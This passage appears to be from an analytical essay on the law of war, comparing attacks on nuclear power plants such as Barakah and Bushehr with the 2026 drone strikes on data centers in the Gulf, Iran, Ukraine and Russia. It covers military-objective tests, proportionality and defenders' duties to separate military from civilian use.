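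The attack on Barakah came closest to causing an accident. The drone hit a generator and cut off outside power to Unit 3, one of the plant's four reactors. Unit 3 then relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, and if those had failed, only the batteries would have remained. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) calls this the first known case of an operating commercial reactor losing off-site power through a military attack. That is probably true only of attacks on a plant's own site, because Russian missiles cut outside power to working reactors in Ukraine in November 2022 by hitting the grid. An IAEA mission later judged the response at Barakah effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

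Grossi thought the attackers wanted a serious accident. He said they had "carefully targeted" the plant and "knew exactly what they were doing", according to Kurdistan24's *UAE Nuclear Plant “Carefully Targeted” in Drone Attack* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that he also considered the attack more dangerous than the situation at Zaporizhzhia, where the reactors had been in cold shutdown for years. If he is right about the motive, Barakah contradicts the hypothesis more directly than Zaporizhzhia does, because the danger of radiation would have been the reason for the attack.

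The evidence for that motive is mostly the choice of target. The attackers probably did not hit by chance a generator whose loss cuts off a reactor's outside power. But the generator stood outside the inner perimeter, where a drone could reach it more easily, and a militia that only wanted to disrupt a quarter of the country's electricity might have chosen it too. The Emirati authorities say the drones came from Iraq, which suggests that militias supported by Iran launched them, but nobody has independently verified who was responsible.

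### Other explanations for sparing reactors

The Independent, reporting on Dolzikova's work, notes that the sites attacked in Syria and Iran were weapons development facilities, and that Zaporizhzhia is the only nuclear power station any army has captured. On this view, attackers spare power reactors because destroying one would do little to stop a country from building a bomb. This explains the choice of targets in the June 2025 war well. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel also hit the unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium, but neither attacked the Bushehr power plant. Russia supplies Bushehr's fuel and has agreed to take it back after use, so the plant was a minor concern for anyone trying to stop an Iranian weapon. An Israeli military spokesman said on 19 June that Israel had struck Bushehr, but the military withdrew the claim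 within hours and called it a mistake.

Those strikes did harm unrelated to fallout. On 20 June, Grossi (2025) told the Security Council in *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* that the attacks had so far caused no radiological release affecting the public. A year later, the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attackers evidently accepted the risk that the uranium could not be verified, or thought that leaving the sites intact was worse.

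Ukraine is a better test because Russia's aim there was to cut the electricity supply, not to stop a weapons program. Nuclear plants provide more than half of Ukraine's power, so they should be Russia's most valuable targets. Russia has repeatedly bombed the country's large thermal and hydroelectric plants, but it has not bombed the working reactors at Rivne, Khmelnytskyi and South Ukraine. It has hit the substations and power lines around them, and in September 2022 a missile landed about 300 meters from the reactors at South Ukraine. Unlike the weapons explanation, fear of a radiation release can account for this restraint, especially since fallout might reach Russia or its ally Belarus, or bring NATO into the war.

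An attacker trying to cut off electricity might also leave the reactor alone because destroying a transformer can stop a plant from delivering power and takes a much smaller weapon than breaking through a containment. Dolzikova expects future attackers to target water and electricity supplies on the "erroneous assumption" that this carries little risk to nuclear safety. Sparing the reactor would protect people only if the attacker understood that it needs water and electricity for cooling.

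Foreign staff are another possible reason for restraint, but at Osirak and Bushehr their presence affected the timing of the attacks at most. Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday because it expected the foreign engineers to have the day off, but a French engineer died. An Iraqi raid on Bushehr in 1987 killed a West German engineer.

Bushehr in 2026 allows a better test, because hundreds of Russians worked there when the war began. In TASS's *Russian-built Bushehr NPP in Iran passed stress test during US strikes*, Alexey Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, credited Vladimir Putin's international contacts with keeping the plant and its Russian staff safe, though he had an obvious interest in praising his president. He also said that most of the Russian specialists left, and RMF24's *Rosyjska ruletka* describes an evacuation in several stages. The reactor was not hit after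 they left, so the presence of foreign staff can't be the main reason it was spared. Washington and Jerusalem may still have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Moscow over a Russian-built plant.

Fear of retaliation explains some cases, such as Kahuta, but it should protect a site whether or not the site contains anything dangerous. Iran linked its missile attack on Dimona to the strike on Natanz, which suggests that retaliation was a real prospect in 2026. Israel may have spared Bushehr partly to keep Iran from seriously targeting the Israeli reactor at Dimona. If so, radiation still mattered indirectly, because it made a retaliatory strike on that reactor more frightening.

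Dolzikova adds that many governments keep these distinctions vague because they want the option of bombing nuclear sites to stop the spread of weapons, and she thinks this has prevented stricter legal bans. The vagueness suits countries with strong air forces, which can condemn any attack on a reactor while remaining free to bomb enrichment plants. Grossi takes a stricter line than these governments and told his board in June that attacking any nuclear facility was "taboo". A true taboo would stop planners from even considering such an attack, but they have considered it many times since 1980.

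### What the neighbors fear

Governments in the Gulf have objected to attacks on Bushehr mainly because of the risk of contamination. The plant is on the coast, about 300 kilometers from Kuwait City and Manama, and these countries get most of their drinking water from desalinated seawater. In March 2025 Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that an attack would entirely contaminate the water and leave "no fish, nothing". He said Qatar had once simulated the effects, found that it would run out of drinking water in three days, and built large reservoirs in response.

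Contamination would be less dangerous if it spread evenly through the Gulf, which holds about 8,600 cubic kilometers of water. Mixing Fukushima's 10 PBq of airborne cesium-137 into all of it would give roughly 1.2 becquerels per liter, about an eighth of the World Health Organization's guidance level for drinking water, and desalination would remove most of the cesium. But mixing would take months or years, and seawater beside the Fukushima plant briefly reached tens of thousands of becquerels per liter. A desalination plant in the path of such a plume would have to close its intakes. Operators elsewhere might close theirs as a precaution until they had test results, and a city with three days of storage would then risk running out of water even if the seawater turned out to be safe.

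The fear returned in 2026, when leaders of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies that includes Qatar and the Emirates, warned that a serious accident at Bushehr would spread radiation throughout the region, according to RTTNews' *Iran's Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant Hit With Projectile* (2026). The article also says that Bushehr is closer to the Gulf capitals than to Tehran, which is true of Kuwait City, Manama, Doha and Abu Dhabi, but not of Muscat. After the Barakah strike, the danger came from a reactor on the Arab side of the Gulf. Grossi warned that the worst cases would require protective measures up to several hundred kilometers away, according to the United Nations transcript of the Security Council meeting.

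These objections had a better chance of influencing Washington than most protests do, because several Gulf monarchies host American forces, but there is little evidence that they worked. The Gulf states objected in 2025 and nobody hit Bushehr, but the attackers had little reason to hit it then. When the Gulf states objected again in 2026, weapons landed on the plant's grounds, though not on the reactor. At most, the objections may have helped keep the reactor off the target list.

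The condemnation of the Barakah attack was broader. In the *Security Council Press Statement on Attack at Barakah Nuclear Plant*, members including the United States, Russia and China condemned the strike as illegal and stressed the danger to civilians and the environment. The drone destroyed one generator. The Council would not have issued a statement if an ordinary power station had lost a generator, so its members were reacting to what might have happened to the reactor.

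### When the danger of radiation invites an attack

Fear of radiation can also make a plant more useful to an enemy. Dolzikova argues that a government might threaten to release radioactive material as a "half-step" between conventional weapons and a nuclear bomb, because people fear radiation out of proportion to its likely effects. The paper *Civil Nuclear Coercion* (2025) proposes a similar general theory, in which states attack nuclear facilities to influence the target government.

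Threats against nuclear plants also arise in conflicts that are not about nuclear weapons. In July 2020, during border clashes with Armenia, a spokesman for Azerbaijan's defense ministry warned that its missiles could hit Armenia's only nuclear plant, Metsamor, with catastrophic results. He was responding to what he called Armenian threats against a reservoir in Azerbaijan. Both threats relied on the release of dangerous forces, which Article 56 is meant to prevent.

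An attacker could also release radioactive material to keep an enemy out of an area. Dolzikova doubts that this would work well. Most armies have some protection against contamination and can keep operating if the mission is important enough, and the wind may carry the material back over the attacker's own troops or into a third country. Threatening a release avoids these problems because no material has to escape.

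Whether danger protects a plant or attracts an attack depends on which effect is larger. Let $V$ be the ordinary military value of hitting the plant and $R$ the harm that a release would do to civilians and neighbors. Let $c$ be what each unit of that harm costs the attacker, through retaliation, lost allies or fallout at home, and $k$ what the attacker gains from it by frightening people. An attack that causes a release is worthwhile if

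$$V > (c - k)\,R$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $V$ is 20, $R$ is 100, $c$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 0.1. The right-hand side is 40, so the attacker holds back, and a more dangerous plant would be even safer from attack. If a militia launches the drones and nobody can prove who sent them, $c$ might fall to 0.2. The right-hand side is then 10, and the attack becomes worthwhile. If $k$ is larger than $c$, a more dangerous plant is a better target. The same plant can therefore be safe from an air force that has to answer for its actions but not from a group that doesn't.

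Attackers can find it more attractive to hit equipment near a reactor than to hit the reactor itself or hold back. When a drone destroys a generator and the backup works, no radioactive material escapes, so the attacker avoids most of the consequences of a release. The strike still causes fear, which at Barakah led to an emergency meeting of the Security Council. This explanation fits the recent cases better than the hypothesis that the danger of radiation simply restrains attackers. The danger seems to have kept heavy weapons away from the cores of power reactors while making the equipment around them worth hitting.

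An attacker gains much less from a near miss at a data center than at a nuclear plant. A drone strike on a nearby generator will not lead people in a neighboring country to stock up on iodine tablets, and if the backup power works, customers may not notice. To frighten people by hitting a data center, an attacker has to interrupt the services they use.

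## The 2026 strikes on data centers and their legality

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf, cutting off banking and other online services. Amazon said drones directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. By early December, armed forces in two wars had attacked or damaged at least nineteen data centers: two in the Emirates, one in Bahrain, two in Tehran, seven in Ukraine, six in Russia and one in Russian-occupied Donetsk.

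| Date in 2026 | Site | Attacker | Reason that the attacker gave or the press reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the Emirates, one in Bahrain | Iran | To identify their role in supporting enemy forces |
| March | At least two sites in Tehran | United States and Israel | One reportedly had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| 1 April | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran | Followed a threat against American technology companies |
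| 21 July | Amazon | Iran | Cloud services for American military intelligence |
| From 23 September | At least six sites in Ukraine | Russia | Use by Ukraine's armed forces |
| 8 to 18 October | Three Yandex sites, one of Sberbank's, one serving VKontakte | Ukraine | Retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers |
| 2 December | A site in Dnipro | Russia | Ukrainian army processed intelligence there |

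### The Gulf and Iran

Amazon first blamed the March outage on connectivity and power problems and later confirmed that drones had hit its buildings. Debris started fires, the fire suppression systems soaked the equipment, and firefighters shut off the power and the generators while they worked.

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network links, so that a customer who uses several can survive the loss of one. The strikes hit two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and one zone in Bahrain had a long power cut. About 60 Amazon services were down or unreliable. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three large Emirati banks among the customers that reported outages, along with the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan and the ride-hailing company Careem. Some affected companies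 had little business in the Middle East and didn't know their work ran there.

Eleven days later the Emirati sites still weren't working normally. In September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*. By then most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or copies they could still reach. The Iranian news agency Mehr dates the notice to 15 September, more than six months after the attack.

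Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and told state media that it had wanted to identify the data centers' role in supporting the enemy. According to Abuwasel, Iranian state media also gave a fuller reason, saying that the American military was using AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies that included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. A drone struck Amazon's Bahrain site the next day, and on 2 April Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft, which denied any hits or outages.

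After another strike on Amazon on 21 July, Iran said the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*.

Much less is public about the strikes on data centers in Iran. SMEX, a digital rights organization in Beirut, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, including one with reported links to the Revolutionary Guards. Georgia Tech lists a Tehran data center of the state-run Bank Sepah among the targets, which may be one of these two. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) describes an American attack on an Iranian data center as a response to Iran's strikes on its neighbors.

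### Ukraine and Russia

On 23 September a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data center that housed equipment of the internet provider UTELS, and about 100,000 households in and around the city lost their connection, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*. The strike that destroyed MiroHost's data center came the same day. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports damage to at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September and to the networks of the telecom companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom.

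After bombing the site, Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used it. President Volodymyr Zelensky replied that "ordinary life is simply a target" (Morales, 2026, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*).

Two weeks later Ukraine did the same to Russia, with drones hitting Yandex's data centers at Sasovo on 8 October, in the Kaluga region on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. The three have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. According to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, Yandex had held drills for losing one of its six data centers, but not for losing three in four days. Customers had trouble with email, taxis and payments, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex then changed its terms of service so that it isn't liable when drone strikes keep it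 from meeting its contracts.

On 14 October Ukraine hit a data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, at Balakovo in the Saratov region, and on 18 October it hit one in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. The Balakovo site was still under construction, and a senior manager said the strike hadn't affected operations. UA.News' *Russian businesses are urgently seeking overseas data centers* also lists a data center of Russia's Federal Tax Service among the October targets, evidently the one in the Nizhny Novgorod region, and mentions an earlier attack on a data center in occupied Donetsk.

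Russian and Ukrainian accounts of the damage differ. Yandex has since said that its three supercomputers were intact and that it had moved them to new sites, according to UA.News' *Rosja planuje umieścić centra danych pod ziemią z powodu ataków ukraińskich dronów*. Most experts consulted by the Associated Press expected repairs to take months, if not years. The strategist Phillips O'Brien thinks Moscow is playing the damage down because it is worried (*Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, 2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but O'Brien's inference is weak evidence that the supercomputers burned, because it would hold whether or not they had.

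### Deaths, injuries and objections

The strikes on data centers seem to have hurt very few people. Yandex said that none of its staff were injured at Kaluga. MiroHost's president told Stokel-Walker that the company's employees were in a shelter elsewhere when a Russian weapon destroyed their building. Amazon did not say whether any of its employees were injured in March.

The Russian attack of 25 September on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district caused the worst casualties. At least three people died, and the city's mayor reported seven injured, including a child (TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026)). Solomianskyi is a large residential district, so some or all of the victims may have been far from any data center.

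No government involved in these wars seems to have argued that data centers as such are off limits. Zelensky objected that Russia was attacking civilian life. In October he told reporters, "We always respond in kind", and confirmed that Ukraine had hit Russian data centers because Russia was hitting Ukrainian ones. A senior official familiar with the operation said that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians it could do the same to them, according to Mitk, an Armenian news site. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, called the attack on Yandex unprecedented and discussed how to protect such sites. The United States answered Iran's strikes by hitting an Iranian data center.

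After the drone strike on a generator at Barakah, by contrast, the Security Council met and nearly eighty states signed a joint statement. The comparison is imperfect, because the March strikes were part of a wave of attacks on the Gulf states that also hit airports, hotels and oil facilities, and governments that condemned the whole campaign had little reason to single out data centers. In October there was no such wave to draw attention away from the issue, but Ukraine's allies still had a reason to keep quiet.

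Independent experts were more willing to object. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, who published an analysis of the Gulf strikes in March, told Mitk's source that Ukraine's strikes probably violated humanitarian law. O'Brien expects armies to treat data centers as legitimate strategic targets from now on. Both may be right, since armies often treat targets as legitimate when lawyers do not.

### Contribution and advantage

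Michael Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, apply the ordinary law of war to the March strikes. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, so customary law governs, but it defines a military objective the same way. The rules on targets bind an aggressor and a victim equally, so they apply whether or not Iran had any right to use force against the Emirates.

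A data center has to meet both parts of that definition, effective contribution and definite advantage. The first is fairly easy to meet. A data center makes an effective contribution if it stores intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs an army's AI tools. It does not if it only stores the personnel files of civilian park rangers, even if the rangers work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

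Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting to be a lawful target. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that its contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association requires a proximate connection. The difference matters for the strike on Bank Sepah, which had absorbed several banks that belonged to Iran's armed forces, so its servers may well process soldiers' pay. The United States treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, and in 2016 it bombed a building in Mosul where the Islamic State kept its cash. The ICRC rejects that reading because almost any profitable business helps to sustain a war through its taxes. In its view, a data center that only moves money is a civilian object, whoever the bank's customers are.

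The requirement of a definite advantage does more to limit attacks. The Pentagon's manual defines "definite" as concrete and perceptible, not hypothetical. Attacking a building doesn't meet this requirement just because the building might be useful to the enemy some day, or because an army once trained an AI model there. If the model already runs somewhere else, bombing the building where it was trained doesn't weaken it.

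Backups make the advantage harder to judge. If an army keeps copies of its software in three buildings, destroying one may change nothing at the front. Schmitt and Klonowska think the attack still offers a definite but limited advantage, and that the limit matters later, under proportionality. UNIDIR also says the assessment must not depend on whether backups exist. This is hard to accept in the extreme case where the software restarts elsewhere within seconds and the army notices nothing. The attacker has then only reduced the enemy's backups by one, which is a concrete advantage only if the attacker can go on to destroy the others. Ukraine's three strikes on Yandex in four days are an example of how an attacker could do this.

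### Use, contracts and doubt

The Intercept (2026) asked whether technology companies' servers are legitimate targets now that the companies work closely with armies. According to Schmitt and Klonowska, an attacker may target a particular building only if it serves the armed forces now or the attacker firmly expects that it will, regardless of the company's contracts with the military.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a large Pentagon cloud contract. The United States generally requires contractors to keep its data inside the country, unless the data is on Pentagon premises or an official authorizes an exception, so American military data was probably not in the Gulf sites. AI might have been a reason for an exception, because an army that uses AI against moving targets wants the computing nearby to reduce signal delay. Schmitt and Klonowska think that if American forces used the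 Gulf sites at all, they more likely ran AI tools there than stored files. They know of no public evidence that American forces did either.

A contract alone does not make a company's buildings lawful targets. If it did, Iran could lawfully bomb an Amazon warehouse that stores only shoes. The same applies to Iran's argument about Claude. Even if American analysts used the model through Amazon's cloud, Iran would have to show that this use ran through the data centers it struck in the Emirates.

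Iran's first stated reason is legally its weakest. An army has to establish what a building is for before attacking it, and a strike meant to identify the building's role does not meet that requirement by the attacker's own account. The July explanation is better because it names a military service, but it still refers to what Amazon does in general, not to what was running at the site.

Mehr accepts that an army may not attack every data center just because some have military importance. It says that lawyers must examine what each site does, but then concludes that Iran's strikes were justified because the sites supported American operations, which is the point in dispute. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Schmitt and Klonowska do not give a verdict because outsiders don't know who used the sites or what Iran knew. Their caution seems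 right about criminal guilt, which depends on what commanders knew and intended. But Iran's own statement is strong evidence that it did not meet its duties before the attack.

The presumption that an object is civilian doesn't require an attacker to be completely certain before an attack. According to Schmitt and Klonowska, the amount of doubt a commander may accept depends on the target's value, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the information is wrong. A commander who is fairly sure that the enemy uses a remote building for missile targeting may attack it, but should check further if the building also stores a hospital's records.

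Russia and Ukraine have both joined Protocol I, which prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. Zelensky's explanation that Ukraine responded in kind is therefore not a legal defense. Russia's attack on a Ukrainian hosting company doesn't make Yandex a military objective, so Ukraine needs a military reason for each site it strikes.

Mitk reports that Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers were meant to disrupt services for military planning and communications. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia's military AI programs have traditionally run separately from commercial developers but depend on some of the same computing resources, chips and specialists. According to Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, Russia also plans to share data on drone attacks with developers, who would use it to train their systems. Mitk cites Kubo Mačák, an expert on humanitarian law,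 as saying that there may be grounds for treating a data center as a military objective if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools. The Kyiv Independent's evidence falls short of that, since it concerns the Russian AI industry as a whole. The case for hitting the unfinished Sberbank site is weaker, because the bank couldn't yet have been running anything there for the army. Ukraine would have to show that there was a firm plan to use the building for military purposes.

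Each of Russia's explanations for its strikes on Ukraine claims that the target had a military use, which is the right kind of legal argument, but outsiders can't check these claims. Ukrainian telecom companies surely carry some military traffic, so the claim is plausible for some of the targets. But Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied countries, and its battlefield management system runs on a public cloud, so the most valuable military software may not have been in the buildings that Russia bombed.

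### Civilian servers in a military objective

If the Emirati sites did run American targeting software, the buildings would be military objectives, and Iran could lawfully attack them provided the attack was proportionate and Iran took feasible precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers next to the military ones counts as a loss in judging proportionality.

The United States and Israel hold that when an attacker can't hit one part of an object without damaging the rest, the whole object is a military objective. The attacker then doesn't have to count damage to the civilian parts. A missile can seldom destroy one rack of servers and spare the next, especially if the building catches fire, so under this view the attacker wouldn't have to count the losses of banks and clinics with data in the building. It would still have to count harm to people inside and damage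 to neighboring buildings.

In the ICRC's view, which many lawyers share, an attacker must still weigh the loss of any servers it can identify as purely civilian, and look for a less destructive way to get the same result. For example, a cyberattack might cut off the army's access to its files, or a small weapon might destroy only the hall that holds the military servers.

| Expected harm from the strike | United States and Israel | ICRC |
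|---|---|---|
| Staff killed or injured | Counts | Counts |
| Fire damage to a neighboring building | Counts | Counts |
| Civilian servers in the same building | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Civilian data on those servers | Doesn't count | Counts only if data is an object |
| Patients who die because a hospital lost its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Customers who can't use their bank for a day | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

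The dispute affects the outcome in more cases for data centers than for most shared buildings. A railway bridge that carries both troops and commuters is a single structure that an attacker either hits or leaves alone, whereas a cloud site may have one military customer among thousands. On the American and Israeli view, that customer can cause the others to lose all their protection. A campus with several separate buildings is less exposed, because the attacker could hit only the one that the army uses.

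Protocol I protects civilian *objects*, and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts thought it isn't, because it can't be seen or touched. Israel takes the same position, but France has said that civilian data such as medical and bank records is protected. The dispute matters in practice because Amazon and Yandex both reported that customers permanently lost data in 2026. Under the ICRC's view, a burned server counts in the proportionality calculation either way, and an insurer can replace it. If data isn't an object, losing the only copy of a company's records adds nothing to that calculation.

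Lawyers on both sides of the dual-use dispute agree that an attacker must consider foreseeable indirect effects that end in death, injury or physical damage. If a strike disables a hospital's systems and patients die, those deaths count, but mere inconvenience does not. Schmitt and Klonowska give the example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts, which would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether the loss of a system's function ever counts when there is no physical harm. By this standard, most of the disruption in the Gulf and in Russia has little or no legal weight, however much it cost.

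Foreseeability weakens the rule further. An attacker can say that it could not have known about the hospital because the cloud company kept its customers secret. But an attacker who knows that little usually can't know that the army uses the building either, so the presumption of civilian status should stop the attack. Secrecy helps only an attacker whose spies have found the military customer and learned nothing about the others. Even then, the commander should assume that a large commercial site has civilian customers who depend on it, because nearly all of them do.

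Data center workers remain civilians even if the building is a military objective. Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War* explains that technology workers lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Replacing a failed disk in a commercial server hall would hardly count as that. But workers' deaths don't make an attack unlawful unless the civilian harm as a whole is excessive, and a data center has a small staff for its size.

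### The defender's duty to separate military and civilian use

Customary law also requires a party to a conflict that uses a data center to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control against the effects of attacks. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) points out that putting military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure "more plausibly targetable" and civilian harm harder to contain.

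The safest precaution is for an army not to use commercial data centers. South Korea built a separate Defense Integrated Data Center for its sensitive documents and plans, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services weren't affected. Israel argues that state-owned data centers can't match the processors and storage that large technology companies offer. That argument has some force, because the duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, and an army may consider its own military success in judging feasibility.

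An army that needs a commercial provider can still ask for separate buildings. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon that can be put on a base, away from civilian customers. Where that isn't possible, Schmitt and Klonowska suggest keeping military work out of data centers that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records. This would reduce the harm from an attack but not the chance of one, and the risk would fall on the businesses still sharing a data center with the army, such as bookshops and food-delivery companies.

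Moving military work abroad is another form of separation. Israeli intelligence reportedly kept intercepted phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the agency's access in 2025. An enemy that bombed servers in a neutral country would be using force against that country, so the UN Charter adds a legal barrier to attack that doesn't exist for a data center in Tel Aviv or Kyiv. However, the arrangement leaves the host country's citizens living near something that a belligerent wants to destroy.

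The duty binds states, not cloud companies. Amazon can decide where to build, but the Emirati government and any army that rents space must consider what an attack would do. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how well to protect them may determine the risks civilians face once a war begins. A government that waits until the first drone arrives can feasibly do very little, because nobody can move a server campus in a week.

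Russia's response to the October strikes partly undermines separation. On 2 November Vladimir Putin signed a decree that requires private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian information resources, and the authorities can requisition that capacity within 24 hours. The decree doesn't make every Russian data center a military objective, because the state may want the space for tax records, and future military use has to be firmly expected, not just possible. But it puts state and private work in the same buildings, and it gives Ukrainian planners an argument they didn't have in October.

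Shadayev's ministry also recommends moving strategic sites underground, reinforcing buildings and keeping backups. These measures fit the duty better. Underground data centers cost 30 to 40% more, and experts expect Russia to build five to ten of them by 2031, of 5 to 10 megawatts each. Ten sites of 10 megawatts would total 100 megawatts, less than the capacity of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit in four days.

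An attacker keeps its duties even when the defender fails to separate military from civilian use. If the American military had secretly rented half of the Emirati sites, Iran would still have had to establish that fact and weigh the harm to civilians.

### Protection without a special norm

The ordinary rules on civilian objects already protect a data center that serves only civilians, and people who break them can be prosecuted. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants over strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid, first for two Russian commanders and then for the former defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff. No special norm protects coal-fired power stations, and the court based the warrants on the ordinary rules on civilian objects and excessive harm. A prosecutor could bring a similar case over the Kyiv data centers if the evidence showed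 that Russia knew they were civilian.

That protection fails when an attacker claims that an army uses the building, because the cloud company won't publish its customer list and nobody can verify the claim before the servers are destroyed. The law protects a nuclear plant even when it serves an army, because of what the plant contains. A shared data center has nothing comparable to justify protecting it when an army uses it.

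The proportionality rule doesn't give data centers much protection either, because it counts deaths, injuries and physical damage. A strike on a reactor could cause all of these over a wide area, so even a government that rejects Article 56 has to weigh them. A strike on a data center kills few people and does little physical damage beyond the site. On the American and Israeli view, damage to the servers doesn't count as civilian harm once an army is using the data center, so there may be almost no civilian harm to weigh against even a modest military advantage.

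## Protected places that release nothing when attacked

Bombing a hospital or a cathedral releases nothing that harms the next town. Bombing a waterworks may release chlorine, but that isn't why armies must spare it. The law of war gives all of these places special protection, so a protective norm does not have to rest on a danger to the surrounding area. It may still need an equally strong basis, and data centers may not have one.

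### Hospitals, monuments and water

| Place | Main rules | Ground | Sign | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Geneva Conventions of 1949, Additional Protocol I | The wounded and sick people inside | Red cross, red crescent or red crystal | Someone uses the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy and ignores a warning to stop |
| Cultural property | Hague Convention of 1954, Second Protocol of 1999 | A heritage that all peoples share | Blue shield | Under the 1954 text, when military necessity "imperatively" requires it. Under the 1999 text, only if the site's function makes it a military objective and the attacker has no feasible alternative |
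| Objects indispensable to survival, such as crops and waterworks | Article 54 of Additional Protocol I | Civilians would starve or have to leave | None | Only soldiers live off the object, or it directly supports military action and an attack would not starve civilians or drive them out |

Hospitals have had treaty protection the longest. The first Geneva Convention covered military hospitals in 1864, and civilian ones followed in 1949. A hospital keeps its protection while it treats soldiers, but this is a weak precedent for a data center that serves both an army and civilians. A data center that processes drone footage helps soldiers who are still fighting, not wounded soldiers who are out of the fight.

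The duty to warn might transfer better to data centers. Before attacking a misused hospital, an army must normally give a warning with a reasonable time limit for the misuse to stop. A similar warning to a cloud company would let it evacuate its staff and copy its customers' data elsewhere. Attackers would dislike this, because the enemy's army would use the same time to move its software.

Armies often break the rule on hospitals. The Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war* cites a World Health Organization count of more than 1,600 attacks on health care in 2024. It is the website of a campaign that the ICRC and six governments started that year to renew respect for international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. Defenders of the emblems reply, in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 Modern Warfare Timeless Emblems*, that most of the protection works unseen and only the violations make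 news. That is plausible but hard to check, since nobody counts the hospitals that armies left alone. Attackers still seem to feel they owe a special explanation. Israel justified its raids on hospitals in Gaza by saying that Hamas operated from them, which invokes an exception to the rule without disputing that hospitals deserve protection.

Monuments are better evidence that a norm against attack can last even when attacks do not injure people. According to the preamble of the 1954 convention, damage to any people's cultural property "means damage to the cultural heritage of all mankind". In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for destroying mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali. The judges remarked, however, that crimes against property are generally less grave than crimes against people. In practice the protection is incomplete. By 2025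 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had verified damage to more than 500 cultural sites in Ukraine, and Russia has not joined the stricter 1999 protocol.

Article 54 prohibits attacks on food and water supplies if the attacker's purpose is to deny people their sustenance. Its list of protected objects is open-ended, unlike that of Article 56. When the International Criminal Court issued warrants in 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, the judges counted fuel and electricity in Gaza among the things that civilians need to survive. Israel rejects the accusations. A lawyer could argue that the list should also include the servers that control a city's water pumps. The purpose requirement would usually defeat that argument, because an attacker who wants to destroy an army's targeting software isn't trying to deprive civilians of water.

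These cases are consistent with the claim that a norm needs a strong ground, because each ground is strong in at least one respect. Destroying a waterworks hurts many people outside the site, some of them permanently, and can send refugees across a border. Destroying a hospital also harms people who would have needed it later. Destroying a monument injures few people or none, but the loss is irreversible, and the convention gives every state a reason to object. The best argument for protecting a data center is that lost data may be gone forever. That argument is weaker than the one for monuments, because a bank can keep a copy of its ledger in Frankfurt, while Saint Sophia Cathedral can't be replaced.

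### Why some prohibitions take hold

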